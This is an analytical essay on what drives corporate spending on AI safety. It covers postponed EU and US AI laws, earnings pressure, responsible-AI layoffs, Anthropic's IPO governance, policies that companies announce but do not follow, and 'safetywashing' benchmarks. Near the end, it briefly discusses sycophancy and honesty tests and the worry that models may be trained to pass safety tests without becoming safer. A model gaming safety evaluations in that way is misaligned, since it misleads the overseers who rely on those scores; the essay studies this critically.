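Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Without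 the postponement, companies would have had to comply before they knew exactly what the duties required.

Colorado has delayed its AI law for longer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says legislators passed a broad act in 2024 that was due to start in February 2026, then moved the date to 30 June. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026 that starts on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

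| Law | What it mainly demands | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Much the same | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Documentation, plus evaluation of the most powerful models | Applies since August 2025 |
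| Colorado: automated decisions | Notices, explanations, human review | Starts 1 January 2027, barring delay |
| California: automated decisions | Notices, and an opt-out or a human appeal | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Safety rules for developers of frontier models | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: AI in employment | No discriminatory use of AI by employers | Applies since January 2026 |
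| Connecticut: AI responsibility act | Employers can't blame an automated system for discrimination | First parts apply since October 2026 |

The dates for New York and Illinois come from AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes the Connecticut act and a California law, SB 813, under which the state will certify independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety claims. That law could matter more to developers than most rules on automated decisions, because it gives outside verification official status.

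Colorado's replacement law changed what companies must do as well as when they must comply. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That duty would have given a bank a strong reason to test its loan model on different groups of applicants. Under the new law, the bank needs notices, explanations for people it turns down and staff who can review decisions. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but this one now gives companies more reason to fund compliance work than testing.

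*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules apply only when a system replaces human judgement. A lender can avoid them by having a person review each decision, as long as the reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A lender might hire and train such reviewers, which would be real safety work, or it might give one employee 200 decisions an hour and rely on nobody checking. Colorado's law is harder to avoid because it also covers tools that only guide or assist a decision, and it has no minimum company size.

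The cost of ignoring these rules also depends on enforcement. Colorado's attorney general has said the state will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. He also complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs.

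Congress could override some state AI laws for three years under a draft bill that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on in June. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to. A company planning its 2027 budget therefore has to guess which of the laws in the table will still be in force.

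### Did spending move when the deadlines did?

The postponements offer a rare chance to separate the influence of law from that of analysts, because legal pressure weakened just as analysts paid AI governance more attention. Between May and July 2026, Colorado narrowed its law and the EU put off its main deadline for high-risk systems by 16 months. In June and July, Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms and its first hype cycle for AI governance. Purchases should have slowed in the second half of the year, especially in Europe, if companies mainly respond to the law, and kept rising if they mainly respond to analysts.

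No public figures on budgets or hiring seem detailed enough to show whether the delay in the EU's AI Act changed how much companies spend on safety work. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks were glad of the extra time, but they may still be spending the same amount.

Gartner's August forecast for 2026 spending on AI governance was 44% lower than its February forecast. The EU's postponement became law between the two, but it may not explain the drop. The forecasts may not cover the same products, and Gartner's analysts could already have allowed for a delay in February, because the European Commission had proposed its changes in November 2025. The August forecast also has spending growing fast in 2027, although the first high-risk duties don't apply until December of that year. Companies might be preparing early, or they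 might have reasons to buy that have little to do with the EU.

Vendors had an interest in keeping up the pressure. Monitaur, which sells governance software to insurers, told them that the EU delay "isn't a reprieve" and that they should use the 16 months to build up their AI governance. The same page advertised Monitaur's place on Gartner's new chart. Monitaur also pointed to an AI evaluation tool from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, due for a nationwide rollout in November. Questions from a state regulator may matter more to an American insurer than a distant deadline in Europe.

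A researcher could learn more from job advertisements, which are public and dated. The study would compare European companies that use high-risk AI with similar American companies that no comparable law covers, and include Gartner clients in both groups. Suppose European adverts for AI compliance staff fell from 100 a month to 80 after the EU announced the delay, while American ones rose from 100 to 110. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the delay reduced European adverts by 30 a month. The "before" period would have to end in November 2025, because companies could have stopped hiring as soon as they heard about the proposal.

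### Do analysts create the pressure or pass it on?

Gartner attributes much of the demand for AI governance platforms to regulation. In February, it said that a "regulatory wave" was turning them "from nice-to-have to a critical necessity", and predicted that AI regulation would quadruple by 2030 and extend to 75% of the world's economies. On this account, analysts mostly alert companies to legal pressure that their own lawyers would have told them about anyway.

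But as analysts pass this pressure on, they can change what companies buy and when. A company that has to document its AI systems could use a spreadsheet, hire a consultant or buy a governance platform, and Gartner's research directs it towards the platform. A company that read the February forecast might also have bought a platform before any AI law applied to it. If lawmakers then postponed the law, Gartner's expectation of regulation, rather than regulation itself, would have caused the spending.

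The best-known surveys of companies don't show why they pay for safety work. IBM's survey covered spending and benefits, and the one by the IAPP and Credo AI covered obstacles.

Asking companies why they invest in responsible AI invites respectable answers, such as earning customers' trust, and if respondents can tick several boxes, most will probably tick regulation too. It would be better to ask who proposed the company's last purchase or hire for this work, what had happened in the month before, and whether the company would have gone ahead if the legal deadline had been two years later. Even then, the answers would probably understate analysts' influence, because an executive who learned about a law from a Gartner report would truthfully name the law as the reason.

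## Do investor pressure and falling enthusiasm cut safety spending?

Investor pressure can probably cut safety spending, since injuries and pollution tend to rise at companies that are close to missing a profit forecast. The effect of falling enthusiasm is less clear, because in recent years companies have never been both disappointed with AI and short of money. Either could counteract the pressure from customers, insurers and regulators to spend more on safety.

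### How an earnings forecast reaches a safety budget

Investors expect a company's earnings per share to match the average of securities analysts' forecasts. If the company falls short, its share price may drop the same day. Executives often own shares, so they care about meeting the forecast, and by the last weeks of a quarter they have a good idea whether they will.

Suppose analysts forecast that a company with 100 million shares will earn $1.00 a share this quarter, but it is on course to earn $0.99, a shortfall of $1 million. The company had planned to spend $1 million that quarter on outside tests of a medical chatbot. Testing costs reduce earnings immediately, so cancelling the tests would close the gap (ignoring tax). If the tests would have cut the chance of a $50 million accident by five percentage points, the company would give up $2.5 million of expected benefit to report an extra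 cent a share. The accident might not happen for years, perhaps under a different chief executive.

Many executives say they would make this kind of trade. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20, and found that 78% would give up economic value for smooth earnings. In the version published in 2005, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target, and 55% would delay a new project even if doing so sacrificed a little value. Graham had expected them to adjust the accounts instead, according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. The answers are more than twenty years old and describe intentions, but the executives had little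 reason to exaggerate their willingness to sacrifice shareholder value.

Outsiders would struggle to spot such a cut. ISBInsight, the research magazine of the Indian School of Business, explains that finance chiefs who cut research usually keep spending at or above the previous year's level, because a drop would be too obvious. They spend less than they otherwise would have, a figure only they know. Such cuts are especially easy to hide when budgets are growing as fast as they are in AI. A company that needs to raise its safety budget from $10 million to $18 million, but raises it to $12 million, can announce 20% growth while funding only two-thirds of the work.

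### Injuries, pollution and patents

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether earnings pressure harms workers. Using US government injury records for individual workplaces, they compared companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Their summary, reposted in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), gives a sample of 868 firms and 35,350 yearly workplace records. Injury and illness rates were 5–15% higher when a firm met or just beat the forecast.

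Firms that only just met their forecasts had more injuries than firms that beat them comfortably. If the cause were simply that busy factories have both higher profits and more accidents, the firms that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most injuries. The firms that only just met them also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which fits the explanation that managers were straining to meet the forecasts. The link between just meeting a forecast and injuries was weaker where workers had unions and where a firm's injury insurance premiums depended more on its claims.

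Pollution follows a similar pattern. American companies release more toxic chemicals in years when they meet or just beat the earnings forecast, and the increase is larger at companies with high environmental ratings. A good rating therefore doesn't show that a company will protect the environmental work it reflects. In *Gone with the wind*, Liu, Shen and colleagues found that Chinese firms under earnings pressure emitted sulphur dioxide at a higher intensity between 2003 and 2012, especially where monitoring and enforcement were weak.

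Analyst coverage may also reduce research that takes years to produce results. He and Tian (2013), in *The Dark Side of Analyst Coverage*, found that companies covered by more analysts produced fewer patents, and that other inventors cited those patents less. To test whether coverage was the cause, they studied companies that lost an analyst because a brokerage closed or merged, a reason unrelated to the companies' own research. Over three years, these companies produced about 18% more patents than similar companies that kept their analysts.

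*Firms’ innovation strategy under the shadow of analyst coverage*, a later study by Toldrà-Simats, Guo and Pérez-Castrillo, used American data from 1990 to 2012 and also found that coverage by more analysts led companies to cut research spending. But those companies bought more innovative firms, invested in start-ups and ended up with more patents, so some of the research they cut may not have been worth much.

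### Analysts as watchdogs

Analysts can also make companies safer by asking questions that managers would rather avoid. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang) found that companies covered by more analysts had lower injury rates, invested more in safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to safety. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Jing, Keasey and colleagues, 2023) used two natural experiments and found that companies released more toxic pollution when fewer analysts covered them.

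These findings don't contradict Caskey and Ozel, who measured how close a company's earnings came to analysts' forecasts, not how many analysts followed it. Being followed by many analysts might make a company more careful all year, but it could still skimp on safety in a quarter when its earnings were a cent short of the forecast.

| Study | Finding | How far it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|
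| Caskey and Ozel | More injuries at firms that only just meet forecasts | Well for tests that a manager can put off until next quarter |
| Liu and colleagues | More pollution under earnings pressure, mostly where enforcement is weak | Fairly well, since many AI rules are new or postponed |
| He and Tian | More analysts, fewer patents | Partly: safety research also pays off late, but patents don't measure it |
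| Toldrà-Simats and colleagues | Less research spending, but more patents | Partly: a developer could buy a safety start-up instead of hiring researchers |
| Bradley and colleagues | More analysts, fewer injuries | Poorly until analysts have comparable figures on harm from AI |
| Jing and colleagues | Fewer analysts, more toxic emissions | Poorly, for the same reason |

The watchdog effect carries over less well to AI safety because it depends on data. American companies have to record injuries and report toxic releases, so an analyst can compare one factory with another. There is no similar requirement to report when an AI agent sends money to the wrong account. Analysts would therefore notice a missed profit forecast much sooner than a skipped safety test.

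At most companies that use AI but don't develop it, though, safety spending is too small for cuts to make up a quarterly earnings shortfall. If a bank with a billion shares cancels $2 million of model testing, it adds a fifth of a cent to earnings per share. The bank is more likely to cut testing when it tells every department to reduce spending by 5%, and the department that pays for the testing has to choose between a test that no law requires and something customers will miss.

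### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Several technology companies cut their responsible-AI teams, which looked for harm in the companies' own products, while reducing staff in 2022 and 2023. In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people. Two months later Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, laid off nearly all of the team that studied whether the company's algorithms were fair. In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from a peak of about 30 members in 2020 to seven. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI.

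Microsoft cut its ethics and society team while laying off 10,000 people, less than 5% of its staff, so the team fared much worse than average. But the team is well known because Microsoft cut it, so it is a poor guide to what happened to safety staff in general. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. It later reported that the number of people working on responsible AI had grown from 350 to more than 400, although that included people who also had another job.

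The layoffs came while enthusiasm for AI was rising fast, so they are little evidence of how companies treat safety when enthusiasm falls, though they are often read that way. Microsoft cut the team two months after announcing a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, when it was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. A team that looks for problems before a launch is most inconvenient when everyone wants to launch quickly. The cuts are evidence of how tight budgets and competition affect safety teams.

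Since then, employers appear to have hired more people for this work. The AI Index reports that roles specific to AI governance grew by 17% in 2025. Many of those jobs may be in compliance, though, and a lawyer who keeps a bank's AI register doesn't replace the engineer at Meta who could object to a feature before two billion people used it.

### What happens after the excitement fades

In *What happens after a hype?* (2010), Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard studied stationary fuel cells, which make electricity and heat for buildings. Press attention and expectations peaked in the early 2000s and then fell, but work on the technology fell much less. Some companies gave up, while others continued, partly because people still believed in the broader promise of cleaner energy.

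Stationary fuel cells eventually found large buyers. In October 2025 the investment firm Brookfield agreed to invest up to $5 billion in powering AI data centres with Bloom Energy's fuel cells. Fuel cells for vehicles have been less successful, and the carmaker Stellantis dropped its programme in July 2025.

The fuel-cell makers were paying to develop their own product, so stopping would have meant leaving the business. A bank that stops testing its AI can stay in business and keep using the AI. Ruef and Markard's findings therefore probably apply better to companies that sell governance software than to companies that buy it.

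For those buyers, disappointment could either lower or raise safety spending. Managers might see safety as overhead on projects that didn't work out and cut it with the rest. Or they might decide that the projects failed because the AI was unreliable, and pay for more testing.

A company's total safety budget can be misleading. A hypothetical bank has ten AI projects and spends $100,000 on checking each, for a total of $1 million. It then cancels five of them. If it sees checking as overhead, it might halve the spending on each remaining project, which would reduce the total to $250,000. If it cancelled the projects because the AI was unreliable, it might instead double the spending on each remaining one, which would keep the total at $1 million. An outsider who saw only the total would miss that increase.

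The overhead prediction is more plausible when projects fail because they cost too much, and the reliability prediction is more plausible when they fail because of errors. Gartner's forecast of cancelled AI agent projects doesn't separate these two causes.

Gartner forecast that spending on securing AI would grow 83% in 2026, a year it placed in the trough of disillusionment. The forecast fits the reliability prediction but is a weak test of it, because total AI spending was also growing fast and few managers had to choose between safety and something else. In 2022 and 2023 money was short and enthusiasm was rising, while in 2026 money was plentiful and enthusiasm was falling. A harder test would come if companies lost faith in AI and had to save money in the same year. They would then probably cut central ethics teams first and keep the tests required by customer contracts longest.

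### What Anthropic told investors

AI developers have begun to face securities analysts directly. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. OpenAI filed for a listing in June. Both companies had called for a global slowdown in frontier AI within the same fortnight (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). In September OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). A company can postpone a listing for many reasons, but by staying private OpenAI avoids quarterly forecasts for now.

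Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. The law therefore requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, helps choose the board.

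Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains how the seven board seats work:

- The trust elects three directors.
- Shareholders elect three, but the founders have 50.1% of those votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, who also needs the approval of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

Ordinary shareholders therefore can't replace the board after a bad quarter, which removes one of the main ways for investors to pressure managers. They can still sell their shares, and a falling price would make raising money more expensive and hurt employees who own stock.

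The founders' control also limits the trust. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust can't make everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. He expects the trust to gain power once enough founders leave, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

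### What a delay would cost

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who at an AI developer could insist on delaying a release if the delay meant missing a revenue target. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help attackers, and the company may delay or restrict the model as a result. Under its safety policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the trust must also approve if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risk other developers already create.

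Sharma suggests that finance chiefs work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which covers the amended filing of 2 November, gives some of the figures for Anthropic. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion and the operating loss was $567 million. Anthropic had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over twenty years, that would be about $11 billion a quarter, which the company would owe whether or not it released a model.

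If a delay had cost a tenth of the quarter's revenue and saved nothing, the loss would have been about $2.3 billion, four times as large. Anthropic could have afforded that, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the listing. It is unclear whether its leaders would accept the loss. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down their willingness to pay "real costs for safety."

Investors had already accepted one large cost that did nothing for Anthropic's profits, $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to these charges and to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing. Without the donation charges, it would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Despite the loss, it raised a record sum 17 days after publishing the figures. Shareholders in a company growing this fast may care more about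 revenue than quarterly profit. If so, they are unlikely to demand that it lay off a few hundred safety researchers, but they would worry a lot about a delay that let a competitor take customers.

Anthropic's dispute with the US government shows that a safety commitment can cost a company sales even if it requires no spending. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

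Nolan also reports a warning about future safety spending. Anthropic's models increasingly do its research, including its safety research. As that continues, the cost moves from researchers' salaries to computing, where safety work competes with paying customers for the same machines. Safety spending would then be harder to measure, because outsiders who counted safety staff would miss much of the work, and a manager could cut that work without laying anyone off.

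### How securities analysts discuss safety

Most analysts who have started covering Anthropic recommend its shares. One of them, Patrick Walravens of Citizens, listed safety built into model development among the company's strengths and unexpected model behaviour among its risks, according to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. He set a price target of $125, about 51% above the offer price of $83.

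As part of the case for buying the shares, Walravens also cited Gartner's forecast that AI spending will grow from $1.8 trillion in 2025 to $7 trillion in 2030. Gartner might therefore also affect safety work through securities analysts' recommendations, and this influence could reduce it. If investors buy shares expecting the market to almost quadruple, a developer that slows down looks as though it is falling behind.

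Melius, a research firm, set a higher target of $155. 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元* reports that Melius expects operating margins above 30%, helped by research and development taking a smaller share of revenue. Research and development presumably includes most safety research, but its share of revenue could fall without a cut in spending. Citizens expects revenue to rise from $52.5 billion in 2026 to $137 billion in 2027. If research and development went from 50% of revenue to 30% (invented percentages), spending on it would still grow from about $26 billion to $41 billion. Anthropic would decide whether safety research got its share of the increase.

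Other comments suggest that investors aren't sure what to make of Anthropic's mission. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that the company's legal form could lead some investors to discount the stock. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but said the score could move to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. In MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), Rob Oliver of Baird called the company a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears" and recommended buying the stock.

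Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing not to let business or political pressure set the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). The share price has put little pressure on that promise. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, while analysts were calling them "a steal" (Chittum, 2026, *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*), and were rising again by 1 December. Anthropic has yet to complete a full quarter as a listed company, so nobody has seen it choose between meeting a forecast and running a safety test.

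### Do companies that disclose AI risks spend more on them?

The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk to investors in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. These disclosures aren't good evidence that safety spending grew over the same period, though it may have. Companies have reason to disclose a risk whether or not they are spending money to reduce it, because a warning is easy to write and helps protect them from shareholder lawsuits for hiding the risk.

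The length of a warning isn't much more informative. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the risk sections of several technology companies' listing documents. Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600. But Meta listed in 2012, and the risk section for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400 words even though it didn't claim that the company's products might end humanity.

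Nobody seems to know whether companies with longer or more detailed AI warnings spend more on safety. Researchers can easily compare the warnings, but companies don't publish their safety spending. Researchers would also have to account for company size, because big companies have more lawyers to write warnings and more money for testing.

Disclosures are more useful when they commit a company to do something. Anthropic's safety policy sets extra safety requirements for when the company meets the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Anthropic said in its 2 November amendment that it might "imminently" meet that definition, and on 10 November that it had. Investors and outside evaluators can therefore look for the work those requirements call for, which they can't do with a general warning that AI is dangerous.

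## How can funded safety work be told from marketing?

The best way to tell funded safety work from marketing is to look for evidence that a company would struggle to produce without doing the work. A company that has tested nothing can easily publish a policy, display a badge or issue a warning. Publishing a failure or giving an outside evaluator access to internal records is better evidence, because a careless company has more to lose by doing so than a careful one.

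### Policies that people don't follow

The idea of decoupling comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Since these structures can get in the way of daily work, organisations keep the two apart and avoid inspecting the work closely. For example, a school might announce a new way of teaching reading. Parents and inspectors see the announcement, but the head teacher rarely visits classrooms, so teachers can carry on as before.

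Investors sometimes reward decoupling, in which a company announces a policy but doesn't carry it out. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied large American companies that announced plans to tie executives' pay to long-term results, a reform that shareholders wanted. Share prices tended to rise on the announcement even if the company never used the plan. In a 2001 study of share buybacks, they found that companies were more likely to announce a buyback and not carry it out when the chief executive had more power over the board.

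Investors could have checked those pay plans in the companies' later filings. Checking whether a company follows its AI safety policy would be much harder, so an empty policy should be at least as easy to get away with. But shareholders care more about executives' pay than about AI testing, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with AI safety announcements.

In Gartner's 2026 survey, 34% of organisations had well-defined AI governance policies but followed them only partly, which suggests that a gap between policy and practice is common. Software Strategies Blog reports that only 7% counted as recognised leaders in ethical AI. Respondents had little reason to exaggerate how often they break their own rules, so the 34% figure could be an underestimate.

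Still, the survey doesn't prove that these organisations wrote their policies for show. A hospital that adopted a policy in March and was still training its staff in June would also have answered "partly", and a bank that follows nine of its ten rules might have too. Surveying the same organisations a year later would help tell them apart, because those that were still catching up should be following their policies more closely by then, while those that only wanted the document probably wouldn't be.

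### Ethics staff without authority

Hiring people costs more than writing a policy, but the people hired may not be able to change anything. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Coworkers were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but ethics staff seldom had the authority to require a change before a launch, so they had to rely on persuasion.

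Three things made this harder. Product managers controlled the time and money, and resisted anything that might delay a launch. Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, while the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on.

Some worked around these problems. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. Others found the work risky for their careers. One man left the company where he had started the ethics programme because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a product and saw nothing to protect him if he did.

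Ali and colleagues also describe means–ends decoupling, in which a company carries out its policy but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. For example, a fairness team might review every product in the week before launch, when it is too late to retrain the model. An outsider who counted staff would correctly conclude that the company was paying for safety work, but customers would be no safer.

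The interviews can't show how common this is. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the most frustrated may have been too afraid to talk. But in a survey of algorithm auditors that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

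For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for the yearly bias audits that a New York City law requires for some automated hiring tools, and found 18 published audits. The law leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether it covers their tools, so outsiders couldn't tell whether an employer without a published audit had used no such tool, decided that its tool was exempt, or broken the law.

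Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 AI companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model files from theft, where 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure public disclosure. A company might guard its models well while saying little about how, but a commitment is much less useful to outsiders if they can't check it.

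### Do governance platforms work?

The 3.4-times advantage that Gartner found for organisations with an AI governance platform could exist entirely because careful organisations are more likely to buy one.

Suppose there are 90 careful organisations and 180 others. Half of the careful ones have highly effective governance, compared with 10% of the others, and owning a platform makes no difference to either group.

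| | Careful organisations | Others | Highly effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a platform | 80 | 20 | 40 + 2 = 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Without a platform | 10 | 160 | 5 + 16 = 21 of 170 (12.4%) |

The organisations with a platform are 3.4 times as likely to be highly effective, even though the software has no effect.

Self-rating could widen the gap if buyers overrated the benefits of what they bought. It could also narrow the gap, because a company whose new platform finds 40 unregistered AI systems may rate itself lower than a company that never looked for them.

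A group of 40 similar hospitals could test the platform fairly by drawing lots to choose 20 that get it now, while the other 20 wait a year. The waiting hospitals would get the same amount of money for other governance work, since otherwise the study might only show that a bigger budget helps. Outside testers, who wouldn't know which hospitals had the platform, would then plant ten faults in each hospital, such as an unregistered chatbot or an approval request with a falsified test report.

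If hospitals with the platform caught 120 of their 200 faults and hospitals without it caught 80 of 200, the platform would have raised detection from 40% to 60%. The faults should include some that a register of AI systems can't reveal, such as a diagnostic tool that makes more errors with older patients. The result would apply only to hospitals, so the study would have to be repeated for banks.

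### Safety scores that rise with ability

A developer can also present ordinary progress as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

Ren and colleagues first combined the results of 12 ordinary tests, in subjects like mathematics and medicine, into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. The score is the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and measured the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

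| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
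| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to model capability. A developer that trained a bigger model could expect a higher score on TruthfulQA and advertise it as progress on safety, even though the model would probably also contain more information about biological weapons.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 90% sure of every answer and gets 90% right, and another is 60% sure and gets 60% right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, where lower is better, adds a term equal to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers. The first model scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the first looks better calibrated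 only because it answers more questions correctly. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure without the extra term.

Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting, as a safety measure, a version of the bias test BBQ that the test's creators had included only for comparison. Its correlation with capability was 76.8%. Ren and colleagues think companies report capability-correlated scores as safety measures partly for public relations, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. They give no direct evidence of motive, and researchers may sincerely believe that their favourite test measures safety.

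A safety improvement is real even if it comes from a more capable model. A medical chatbot that makes fewer false statements is safer for patients, whatever the reason. But if the improvement would have come anyway, it isn't evidence that the company paid for safety work. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is good.

The exact figures may also be out of date, because the 26 models date from 2024 or earlier and a test's correlation can change as models improve. In 2025, some of the same researchers published MASK, a test that separates honesty from knowledge by checking whether a model will contradict its own beliefs. Larger models scored higher on knowledge but were not generally more honest.

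A newer problem is that developers may train models on material that teaches them to do well on safety tests without becoming safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened with the alignment benchmarks that companies report. A low correlation between benchmark scores and capability wouldn't rule it out.

### What a badge tells a buyer

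In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a qualification can help employers identify able workers even if it teaches nothing, as long as able workers can earn it more easily than others. The same reasoning applies to a vendor trying to prove that its product is safe.

Suppose a contract is worth 100 to a vendor, and the buyer will sign only if the vendor has passed an open test, meaning one whose results an outside tester publishes, pass or fail. A careful vendor pays 40 for the test. A careless vendor would have to spend 150, because its product keeps failing and needs repairs, so only the careful vendor would profit from taking the test. Another buyer accepts a badge, which costs either vendor 10 and so doesn't show which one is careful.

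| What the buyer asks for | Careful vendor's gain | Careless vendor's gain | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open test | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 150 = −50 | Only careful vendors |
| Badge | 100 − 10 = 90 | 100 − 10 = 90 | Both |

Only a careful vendor gains by taking the open test, so buyers can use it to help identify careful vendors. The badge doesn't help them do this, because if half of all vendors are careless, half of those with the badge are careless too.

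Making the badge more expensive wouldn't fix this. At a price of 90 both vendors would still buy it, and at 110 neither would. The open test works because it costs the careful vendor 40 and the careless vendor 150, so only the careful one will pay for it when the contract is worth an amount between the two. Neither will pay if the contract is worth less than 40, and both will if it is worth more than 150. If the careless vendor spends its 150 on real repairs, the buyer still gets a safer product, but if it spends the money on learning to beat the test, the buyer is fooled.

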